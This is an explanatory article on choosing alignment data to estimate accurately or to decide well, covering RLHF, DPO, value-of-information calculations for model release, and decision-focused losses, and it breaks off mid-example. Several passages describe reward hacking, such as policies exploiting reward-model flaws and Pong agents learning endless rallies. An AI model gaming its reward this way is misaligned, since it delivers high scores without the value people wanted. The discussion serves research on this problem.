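# Collecting alignment data to estimate accurately or to decide well

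## Preference data, safety tests and the decisions they serve

Alignment data are the judgments and test results that developers gather to make an AI system behave as people want and to check whether it does. For a large language model, they come in two main forms. In a preference comparison, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In a safety test, someone gives the model an input that might bring out harmful behavior and records the result. Both take time and money, and nobody can compare every pair of answers or try every input, so developers have to choose which comparisons to label and which tests to run.

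Which data a developer should collect depends on what the data are for. The developer may want an accurate estimate, such as the probability of a harmful answer or a score that predicts human judgments, or may want to make a particular decision well, such as which of two models to release. The same data often serve both purposes, but when they do not, a developer can spend a whole testing budget on more accurate estimates that do not improve the decision.

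### From comparisons to release

After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to instructions. The remaining steps follow roughly in the order below.

| Stage | What the developer measures | Choice that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | Which of two answers a judge prefers | Which pairs to train on |
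| Reward model (a model that scores answers) | How well its scores predict comparisons kept out of training | Which reward model to train against |
| Policy training (the policy is the language model itself) | The scores of its answers and its drift from the starting model | Which saved version to keep |
| Red-teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that cause harmful behavior) | Which inputs succeed, and how | What to repair |
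| Safety evaluation | Failure rate or dangerous capability on specified tests | Whether the model is below the release threshold, a limit fixed in advance |
| Release | The evidence so far, and later reports from use | Release, restrict or withhold |

In practice, developers repeat this loop many times. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which teams keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models.

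Preference datasets have grown. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022) on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 used about 260,000 preference pairs, of which a heuristic supplied 125,000 and the model GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. AI judges are far cheaper than people, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. A small contract with a labeling company for human data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and a team that picks the wrong comparisons may not find out until it has spent most of the money.

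### How comparisons shape a model

To get from "A is better than B" to a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. The developer fits a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

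Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model in the judge's place. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective, for prompts $x$ and answers $y$, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the one has moved from the other. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving.

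Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the best policy under the objective above has a known form: it multiplies the old probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely before training, and one leads by 1 in reward. With $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy gives the better answer 88 percent of the time. Running the formula backwards, one can read the reward off the policy:

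$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the last term. The developer can then put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the comparisons in one step.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the answers is very good, but also that the reward model overrates one, which Liu and colleagues consider the method's main danger.

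### Beliefs, active learning and information gain

To choose data sensibly, a developer needs to describe what is still unknown. Bayesian methods do this with a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, given the data so far. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, kept such a distribution over the reward for a robot's grasps. The robot learned from the distribution's mean, and the researchers asked a human expert for a rating only where the spread was large compared with the noise in the expert's ratings. Exact posteriors are impractical for large neural networks, so researchers often train an ensemble of reward models on resampled data and use the disagreement among them as a proxy for uncertainty.

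Active learning means choosing which items to label instead of labeling whatever comes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes its usual purpose as picking the most informative samples so that limited labels improve the model as much as possible. The formula that ranks the candidates is called the selection rule or, in much of the literature, the acquisition function.

One common rule ranks questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about a stated quantity after an observation. If $\theta$ is that quantity and $q$ a possible question,

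$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{answer}, q)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)\,\big]$$

Suppose a developer thinks users are equally likely to want short answers or long ones, which is one bit of uncertainty. In one comparison, the short answer would win 90 percent of the time if users like brevity and 10 percent if they do not. Either label would leave the developer 90 percent sure of one hypothesis and reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. A second comparison has two answers of the same length that would split users evenly under either hypothesis. Its label is as unpredictable as possible, but the gain is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) objects that rules that seek the least predictable label lead to the questions that are hardest for a human to answer, and fail to separate randomness in the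 answer from ignorance about the reward.

The stated quantity matters because the same questions can rank differently by information gain about every parameter of a reward model than by information gain about which policy is best.

### The two aims of collection

Estimation-focused collection chooses data to reduce the error or uncertainty of an estimate, regardless of how the estimate will be used. The target might be a failure rate or the parameters of a reward model, and the criterion might be expected squared error, posterior variance or information gain about that target.

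Decision-focused collection starts with a list of options and a measure of how good each one would be. The developer will choose the option that looks best after the data are collected, and selects which data to collect by how much they are expected to improve the outcome of that choice. This expected improvement is called the value of information. It is zero if every possible result would leave the same option looking best, even if the data would make every estimate more accurate.

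Two finalist models show the difference. Suppose a developer will release either A or B, whichever fails less often. Half of the risky requests concern weapons and half concern self-harm. Both models send weapons requests through the same filter, so the developer knows that they fail there equally often, though not how often. Tests so far give these counts:

| Test category | Failures in 100 tests | Standard error |
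|---|---|---|
| Weapons, shared by A and B | 10 | 3.0 points |
| Self-harm, model A | 5 | 2.2 points |
| Self-harm, model B | 8 | 2.7 points |

If the developer tests wherever the standard error is largest, the next batch goes to weapons. With 10,000 tests there, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points and the developer would know both models' overall failure rates more accurately, but the choice between them could not change. If $w$ is the shared weapons failure rate and $a$ and $b$ are the self-harm failure rates, the overall rates are $(w+a)/2$ and $(w+b)/2$, so $w$ cancels when they are compared. The choice depends only on self-harm, where A's lead of 3 points is still smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 3.5 points.

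The example works only if the developer knows that the weapons rates are equal. If each model had just happened to fail 10 tests, more tests might reveal a gap. If the developer had the option of releasing neither model, $w$ would also matter, because both models might exceed a release threshold.

Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented at a 2016 workshop, describe the same structure for an agent that must pay to see its rewards. Some situations are unavoidable: every game of chess passes through the starting position, however one plays. Knowing the reward there cannot help anyone choose between strategies, so the agent should never pay for it. One of their test environments is a long corridor that forks at the end, and ideally the agent pays to see only the two end states. (This assumes that the reward in the corridor carries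 no hint about the rewards at the fork. If it did, paying for it could make sense.)

Twenty tests can be worth running together even if none of them would be worth running alone. One more observation usually does not change which option looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time may put their value at nearly zero and stop collecting data too early.

### An old distinction in preference learning

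Researchers distinguished accurate estimates from good decisions well before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) worked on robots whose human supervisor could rank demonstrations but could not write down a reward. They said the goal is a competent policy, and an accurate estimate of how well policies perform is only a means to it. Their starting criterion valued a new demonstration by adding how good it would be if the expert preferred it to how good the current best would be if the expert did not, with each weighted by its probability. They then built an approximation that takes less computation. In two simulated problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

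Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the approach to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but used a simpler method. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They fitted an ensemble of three reward predictors, drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show, and sent the labelers the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of information, citing both Akrour's group and Krueger's, but left that to future work.

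In the 2017 paper, some tasks went better when the researchers chose queries at random instead of by predictor disagreement. The experiment does not show why, but one plausible reason is that predictors can disagree strongly about behavior the agent is about to abandon anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly notes that queries can be wasted on situations the current policy may never visit. The problem with collecting all labels at the start of training was clearer. The predictor then captured only part of the true reward, and some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to endless rallies.

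Researchers also had little incentive to improve the rule at the time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 and the computing about $25, and concluded that further savings on labels already had diminishing returns. That argument is much weaker at today's contract prices for labels.

Some researchers have since designed rules that select queries based on the resulting policy, and the 2023 survey lists several. Much of the field still aims to estimate the reward accurately. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) criticizes ensemble disagreement as a crude approximation of optimal information gain, whereas the 2017 criticism was that it crudely approximated the value of information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) states the goal as reaching the same reward model quality with fewer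 queries to human labelers.

The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues likewise describes active learning as a sequence of comparisons, each chosen to make the estimated reward model more accurate on a limited budget. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is most informative about the parameters when the two answers differ strongly in their features and the outcome is uncertain. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures this uncertainty, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. It is 0.25 for an even match and under 0.05 when one answer's reward is higher by 3. A standard design rule picks the batch of comparisons that most reduces uncertainty about all parameters jointly, without taking into account whether a parameter affects which policy comes out best.

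Yet two subsections later, the same survey gives a reason to care about the difference between estimating accurately and deciding well. Its discussion of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores for answers that people would not value, points out that the learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it was trained on and still be badly wrong about the few answers that a policy trained against it will learn to produce. According to the survey, the relevant quantity for the policy is the gap in true value between the highest-scoring answer and the best answer available.

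## How much a measurement is worth to a decision

To choose data for a decision, a developer has to estimate how much an observation is worth before making it. Decision theorists worked out how to do this in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) applied utilities and subjective probabilities to the economics of sampling. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used the example of a construction company that is about to bid for a contract and would like to know the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay to find out is its expected profit if it could see that bid before choosing its own, minus its expected profit from the best bid it could make without seeing it.

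### Perfect information and sample information

Let $\theta$ be the unknown state of the world, $a$ an action and $U(a,\theta)$ the payoff. Someone who has to act on present beliefs picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what they would gain on average by learning $\theta$ first:

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

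Real tests produce data $y$ that only hint at $\theta$. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing such data before acting:

$$\mathrm{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

We have not yet observed $y$, so the outer expectation averages over every possible result, weighted by its probability under current beliefs. EVSI cannot exceed EVPI.

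Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) work through a public health case in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. Their model predicts that halving traffic emissions would avert about 375 strokes a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 120 to 800. Suppose an authority will halve emissions only if it expects this to avert more than 500 strokes a year. With an estimate of 375, it does nothing. Learning that the true number is 600 would lead it to act and avert 100 more strokes than the 500 needed to justify the policy. Learning that the true number is 200 would gain nothing, because the authority would have done nothing anyway. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average of these gains over all the plausible numbers.

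Jackson and colleagues also define the value of learning one parameter exactly while the others stay uncertain. In the earlier choice between models A and B, this value is zero for the weapons failure rate that the two models share. A study is worth running if its EVSI exceeds its cost, and the best sample size is the one that makes this difference largest.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a model's harmful-answer rate is either 1 percent (a good model) or 5 percent (a bad one). Releasing a good model is worth +10, releasing a bad one is worth −20, and holding back either is worth 0. If the developer believes with probability $p$ that the model is good, the expected payoff of release is $10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$, which is positive when $p$ is above two thirds.

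At $p = 0.8$ the developer would release, with an expected payoff of 4. With perfect information it would release only a good model, for an expected payoff of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. Perfect information is therefore worth $8 - 4 = 4$, and no test, however long, can be worth more.

Now suppose the developer can first run 20 test prompts, drawn independently.

| Harmful answers in 20 | Probability | Belief in "good" afterwards | Better action |
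|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 90% | Release |
| 1 | 20.8% | 64% | Hold back |
| 2 or more | 6.6% | 25% or less | Hold back |

After a clean run, release has an expected payoff of about 7.04. Testing first and releasing only after a clean run is therefore worth $0.726 \times 7.04 = 5.11$. Without the test, the developer's expected payoff was 4, so the 20 prompts are worth 1.11. A single harmful answer is enough to stop the release, because 64 percent is slightly below the break-even point.

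At $p = 0.95$ the expected payoff of release is 8.5 and perfect information is worth 1. A harmless answer to one prompt raises the belief to 95.2 percent, and a harmful one lowers it to 79 percent. Both are above two thirds, so the developer releases either way and the prompt is worth exactly 0. Two prompts are worth slightly more than 0, because two harmful answers would lower the belief to 43 percent and lead the developer to hold the model back, but the chance of that is about 1 in 4,500.

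Here the calculation needs only a few binomial probabilities. For models with many uncertain inputs, Jackson and colleagues describe a method based on simulation and regression. The analyst draws several thousand values of $\theta$ from current beliefs and, for each draw, simulates the data the study would yield and the payoff of every action. The analyst then fits a flexible regression of each action's payoff on a summary of the data, which estimates that action's expected payoff given those data. To estimate what the data are worth, the analyst takes the highest fitted payoff in each draw, averages these across draws, and subtracts the average payoff of the action that looks best without data.

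### Why the value is never negative

Let $a_0$ be the action that looks best now. After any result $y$, the decision-maker can still choose $a_0$, so the best action given $y$ has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a_0$. Averaged over all possible results, the expected payoff of $a_0$ is the same as it was before the test. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) therefore can't be negative, and it equals zero exactly when $a_0$ remains a best action after every possible result.

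A graph of the best available payoff in the release example against the belief $p$ shows why a measurement can be worth zero. The payoff is flat at 0 until $p$ reaches two thirds, then rises in a straight line to 10. Data can move the belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the current belief. If they all lie on the same straight segment, the average payoff is also unchanged, so data have value only if they could move the belief across two thirds.

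This proof leaves out the cost of the data and assumes a single decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly, which people don't always do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor who receives advice from an AI system that has already seen some of the same test results. A doctor who treats the advice as independent evidence counts those results twice. In the model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the doctor decides worse with the advice than without it, even though the advice carries new information. A release committee could make the same mistake with two red-teaming reports based largely on the same transcripts.

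The proof also assumes that nobody else reacts. In a market, buyers who know that the seller is better informed may refuse to trade, and then the seller would have been better off knowing less.

### Looking one step ahead

In the release example, whether each extra observation is worth a little less than the one before depends on where the developer starts.

| Test prompts | Value at 80% belief | Value at 95% belief |
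|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.89 | 0.57 |
| Perfect information | 4 | 1 |

At 80 percent, the first prompt is worth 0.12 and the average over 20 prompts is 0.055, so returns diminish. At 95 percent, the average value per prompt rises from 0 for one prompt to 0.0008 for two, 0.0052 for 20 and 0.0057 for 100. This average must eventually fall, because the total value can't exceed 1.

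Suppose each prompt costs 0.002. A developer at 95 percent who asks only whether the next prompt pays for itself will never start testing. Looking two prompts ahead doesn't help either, as two prompts cost 0.004 and are worth 0.0016. But 20 prompts cost 0.04 and are worth 0.10, and 100 cost 0.20 and are worth 0.57. A rule that values observations one at a time is most likely to stop too early when the developer is already fairly confident and each test is weak. One remedy is to value whole batches of different sizes. (A developer who can also stop partway through a batch does at least as well, since early results may settle the matter.)

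The same thing happens with different kinds of evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who will treat a rare disease only above some level of confidence. Neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's advice is enough to reach that level alone, so each is worth little by itself, but together they can be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's value to someone who already has other information can be any multiple of its value alone, including zero.

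### An estimate is a decision too

So far the actions have been "release" and "hold back". But a developer who wants an accurate failure rate also has to choose something, namely which number to report. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the reported number and the true quantity $Y$. The best report is then the mean of the developer's beliefs, and the expected penalty is their variance. If we put this into the formula for EVSI, the value of the data is the expected fall in variance:

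$$\mathrm{EVSI} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid y)\big]$$

With a logarithmic penalty, the developer reports a probability distribution $q$ and loses $-\log q(\theta)$, where $q(\theta)$ is the probability the report gave to the true value $\theta$. The developer does best by reporting its actual belief, and the value of the data is then the expected fall in entropy, which is the information gain defined earlier. Collecting data to estimate accurately is therefore a special case of collecting data to decide well, where the decision is what to report.

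Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took a measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, recounts how Raiffa and Schlaifer, and then Morris DeGroot in 1962, generalized Lindley's approach to other losses. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that maximizing expected information is the same as maximizing expected utility for a particular set of actions, under a reasonable restriction on the utility function.

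Conversely, *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn any decision into a scoring rule for beliefs. Someone reports a probability, the decision-maker takes the action that would be best if that probability were right, and the payoff is the report's score. In the release example, every report above two thirds scores +10 if the model is good and −20 if it is bad, and every report below two thirds scores 0. If the model is good, reports of 70 percent and 99 percent therefore get the same score, whereas under the logarithmic penalty they would lose 0.51 and 0.01 bits.

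Researchers who disagree about whether to collect data for an estimate or for a decision are disagreeing about which loss function to use. In *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, Feldman let any nonnegative, continuous, concave function of beliefs measure uncertainty, and each such function has its own ordering of experiments. *Changes in Utility as Information* cites DeGroot for the result that any suitably regular convex function that assigns a value to beliefs comes from some decision problem.

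The single prompt at 95 percent belief shows how far two losses can differ. By the logarithmic loss it is worth about 0.003 bits, a small amount but more than zero. For the release decision it is worth nothing. The logarithmic curve bends everywhere, so any observation that could move the belief at all has positive value. (That is true only on average. If the answer turns out to be harmful, the developer's uncertainty about whether the model is good rises from 0.29 to 0.74 bits.)

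Bernardo argues for the logarithmic loss on the grounds that a scientist typically has no clear idea of the utility of the results. This fits basic research better than a release decision, where the developer can usually say at least roughly how bad each mistake would be. A general-purpose loss also has no built-in monetary value. As Jackson and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know whether a study is worth its cost must first say what they would pay for a given reduction in variance. In a decision problem, that value follows from the payoffs.

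### When one experiment is better for every decision

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to settle on a loss. David Blackwell found the exact condition in papers of 1951 and 1953. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states it as three equivalent properties of two experiments, E and F:

- One can produce F's results by adding noise to E's.
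- Anyone who sees E's results can carry out every strategy that is possible with F's.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any loss, likes E at least as much as F.

According to Ginebra, the noise condition means that one can use a result from E and a random number to simulate data with the same distribution as F's, without knowing $\theta$.

Suppose one grader labels answers perfectly and another gets one label in ten wrong at random. Anyone with the perfect labels can produce the noisy kind by flipping one in ten at random, so the perfect labels are at least as good for any decision. Likewise, 20 prompts are at least as good as the first ten of them. When the belief is 80 percent, one perfectly labeled prompt is worth 0.12, but one noisily labeled prompt is worth 0 because a noisy "harmful" label is too weak to lower the belief below two thirds.

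Most pairs of experiments don't stand in this relation. Compare an ordinary test prompt, on which a good model fails 1 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent, with a much harder prompt on which the rates are 50 and 70 percent. Each is worth the following to the developer in the release example:

| Starting belief in "good" | One ordinary prompt | One hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (would release) | 0.12 | 0 |
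| 60% (would hold back) | 0 | 0.60 |

A failure on the ordinary prompt is strong evidence that the model is bad, so it can stop a release, but a harmless answer is almost no evidence either way. A harmless answer to the hard prompt is fairly good evidence that the model is safe, enough to persuade a developer who was going to hold the model back to release it. Which prompt is better depends on the decision and, even with the payoffs fixed, on the developer's starting belief about the model.

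Ginebra also gives the condition for linear measurements with normally distributed noise of known size, which is close to how researchers often analyze sets of preference comparisons. One design beats another for every decision only if it estimates every weighted combination of the parameters at least as precisely. If it gains precision about one parameter but loses it about another, which design is better again depends on how the data will be used. Blackwell's ordering can therefore help a developer who doesn't yet know the data's use rule out some wasteful designs, but it seldom identifies the best one. It also doesn't account for cost, and perfect labels may be better for every decision but not worth ten times the price.

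### Claxton's case against significance tests

If the payoffs of the decision determine what data are worth, conventional standards of statistical evidence need some other justification. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, took up this problem for health services that must decide which treatments to fund. As Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, restate the position, rules of inference are "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to such choices. The premises, in the version given by the blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, are these:

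1. The aim is to get as much health as possible from a fixed budget.
2. The decision-maker must choose one of several mutually exclusive options.
3. The choice cannot wait.
4. A loss of a given size counts the same whether it comes from adopting the worse treatment or from failing to adopt the better one.
5. An option gets no extra credit for being current practice.

One should therefore choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. A significance test violates the last two premises because it requires strong evidence for making a change and none for keeping the current option.

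In the earlier choice between models A and B, A's lead on the self-harm tests was well short of statistical significance. Still, if the developer had no prior reason to favor either model, there is about a four in five chance that A fails less often. If the developer must release one of them today, a rule that keeps B because it is already in use would select the model that probably fails more often.

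Uncertainty still matters in this argument, but only for deciding whether to gather more data. *Decision curve analysis*, which concerns statistical models that guide medical treatment, takes the same view. It warns that requiring statistical significance could take samples in the millions and would delay the use of better methods.

The weakest premise is that the choice cannot wait. The blog post ends by noting that a funder can always keep the money and wait for more evidence. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by Kevin McCardle in which a firm considering a new technology can pay for more information in each period. The best policy is to adopt the technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower threshold, and keep collecting information in between. The thresholds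 converge as the uncertainty shrinks. When the firm can wait, the right action therefore depends on how uncertain it is as well as on its best estimate.

Some decisions are also hard to undo. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* compares approving a treatment while research continues with withholding approval until the data are in. When approval brings large unrecoverable costs, waiting can be better even if the regulator could later reverse the approval. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

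These objections show that picking the higher mean isn't always right, but they don't justify the significance test. Waiting is another action with its own payoff, and the payoffs can account for irreversibility and unequal losses. In the release example, a bad release loses twice as much as a good one gains, so the break-even belief is 67 percent instead of 50. A developer who insisted on 95 percent belief would be acting as if a bad release lost 19 times as much as a good one gains. That may be right for some models, but the developer should justify that ratio directly rather than adopt it by convention.

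The more practical difficulty is finding the starting belief that the calculation requires. Bader and colleagues note that planners of trials for new treatments usually have no earlier study to derive one from. They instead assume a plausible difference between the treatments and add patients until the next pair costs more than the expected loss it prevents. They applied this method to a trial of telemedicine for nursing-home residents with chronic wounds, where the decision would affect 52,000 patients a year for 20 years. The expected cost of a wrong choice would be €10.4 million after a trial with 100 patients, €1.3 million after 200 and about €216,000 after 300. Each additional pair of patients would cost about €4,500, so the best trial size was 328 patients.

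A conventional significance calculation gave 306. The two figures may not be this close in other cases, because only the earlier calculation uses the number of people the decision affects and the cost of each participant. But the planner still has to guess the difference the trial is meant to measure, and the result depends on that guess. In the release example, the same 20 prompts are worth 1.11 to a developer who starts at 80 percent and 0.10 to one who starts at 95 percent.

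## Prediction error and the loss from a wrong decision

A reward model predicts how good each answer is, and in best-of-N sampling the user sees the answer with the highest predicted quality. Developers usually train the model to predict accurately, but they could instead train it on the quality of the choices its predictions lead to, an approach known as decision-focused learning. Much of the theory comes from operations research, where a typical problem is to predict the travel time on every road in a city and then send a truck along the route with the shortest predicted time.

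### The loss from a wrong choice

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced the SPO loss, which scores a prediction only by the decision it leads to. Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $w^*(\hat c)$ the permitted decision that would cost least if the predictions were right. Then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

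The SPO loss is the regret of the decision, the value lost by taking the chosen option instead of the best one. When the choice is among a few answers, we can treat an answer's value as a negative cost. The SPO loss is then the true value of the best answer minus the true value of the answer with the highest predicted value.

Suppose three answers to a prompt have true values of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and compare two sets of predictions:

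| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | | |
| Close predictions | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| Rough predictions | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0675 | 0 |

The close predictions have less than a hundredth of the squared error of the rough ones, but they rank answer 2 first, and choosing it gives a loss of 0.05. The rough predictions overrate answers 1 and 3 by 0.30 each but still rank the right answer first.

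Accurate predictions do limit regret. A wrong answer can rank first only if the errors on it and on the best answer add up to at least the true gap between them, so regret is never more than twice the largest error. The close predictions are all off by at most 0.03, so their regret could not have exceeded 0.06. Errors of 0.30 can lead to a regret of up to 0.60, and it was partly luck that the rough predictions did not lead to a larger regret.

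Doubling every prediction leaves the SPO loss unchanged, so a score of 0.90 from a model trained on it has no fixed meaning. A developer who trained a reward model on this loss alone could not tell from the scores whether even the best answer was good enough to show. A model that gave every option the same score could also reach zero loss if ties were broken in its favor, so Elmachtoub and Grigas count a tie as if the decision-maker had picked the worst of the tied options.

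### A loss with a usable gradient

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Regret gives this procedure nothing to work with. If we raise the close prediction for answer 1 from 0.57 to 0.575, answer 2 still has the highest score and regret stays at 0.05. It stays there until the prediction passes 0.58, then drops to zero at once. Regret is a step function of the predictions, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist. (This holds for choices from a finite list and for linear programs. If the best decision shifts gradually with the predictions, as it can for an investment portfolio with a limit on its variance, the gradient need not be zero.)

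Elmachtoub and Grigas get round this with a substitute loss, SPO+:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w}\,\{(c - 2\hat c)^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

where the maximum is over all permitted decisions. SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss, and it is convex in the predictions, so it has no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in when the model is linear. For a choice among answers with true values $v_i$ and predictions $p_i$, where answer $b$ is truly the best, it simplifies to

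$$\max_i\,(2p_i - v_i) - (2p_b - v_b)$$

This loss is zero when the best answer's predicted lead over each other answer is at least half its true lead. For the close predictions, $2p_i - v_i$ is 0.54, 0.61 and 0.10, so the loss is $0.61 - 0.54 = 0.07$. For the rough predictions it is 1.20, 0.25 and 0.70, and the loss is zero.

The close predictions now have a useful gradient. The loss falls by 2 per unit increase in the prediction for answer 1 and rises by 2 per unit increase in the prediction for answer 2. One step of size 0.01 changes the predictions to 0.59, 0.56 and 0.10, which give the correct choice and an SPO+ loss of zero. If the predictions for answers 1 and 2 had been 0.58 and 0.57, regret would already have been zero, but SPO+ would have been 0.03, and training would have continued until answer 1 had a larger lead. Similarly, in two-class classification, the SPO loss is the number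 of mistakes, and SPO+ is the hinge loss that support vector machines use.

Minimizing a substitute loss does not always minimize regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ does, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, if the costs have a continuous distribution symmetric about its mean and the mean costs have a single best decision. They also construct examples in which SPO+ leads to the wrong decision because the distribution is not continuous or not symmetric. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu, 2021) bounds the regret that can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+ because the SPO loss is too hard to minimize directly.

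Under the same conditions, though, ordinary squared error also leads to the best decisions. SPO+ is preferable because real models often cannot represent the true costs. Such a model inevitably makes errors, and the training loss determines where they occur.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a choice between two roads. Each road's cost is a curved function of a single feature, and the model fits a straight line to each. The least-squares lines run close to the data but cross far from the point where the better road changes, so the model picks the wrong road for every case between those two points. The lines fitted with the SPO loss are far from the data but cross in the right place, so the model's choices have zero regret on the training data.

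The researchers then simulated routes across a grid with 40 road segments. They used linear models to predict costs that were in fact polynomials of degree 1 to 8. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. Random forests, a more flexible method, did worst with 100 training examples but matched SPO+ with 5,000.

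### When estimating first works better

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that the advantage can reverse when the model has the correct form. In its simplest example, the decision-maker sees a number $x$ between −1 and 1, chooses +1 or −1, and incurs a loss equal to the choice multiplied by $x$, plus noise. The model predicts a mean loss equal to the choice multiplied by $x - \theta$, and the decision-maker has to learn from $n$ observations that $\theta$ is zero. An error of $\theta$ causes a regret of $\theta^2/2$.

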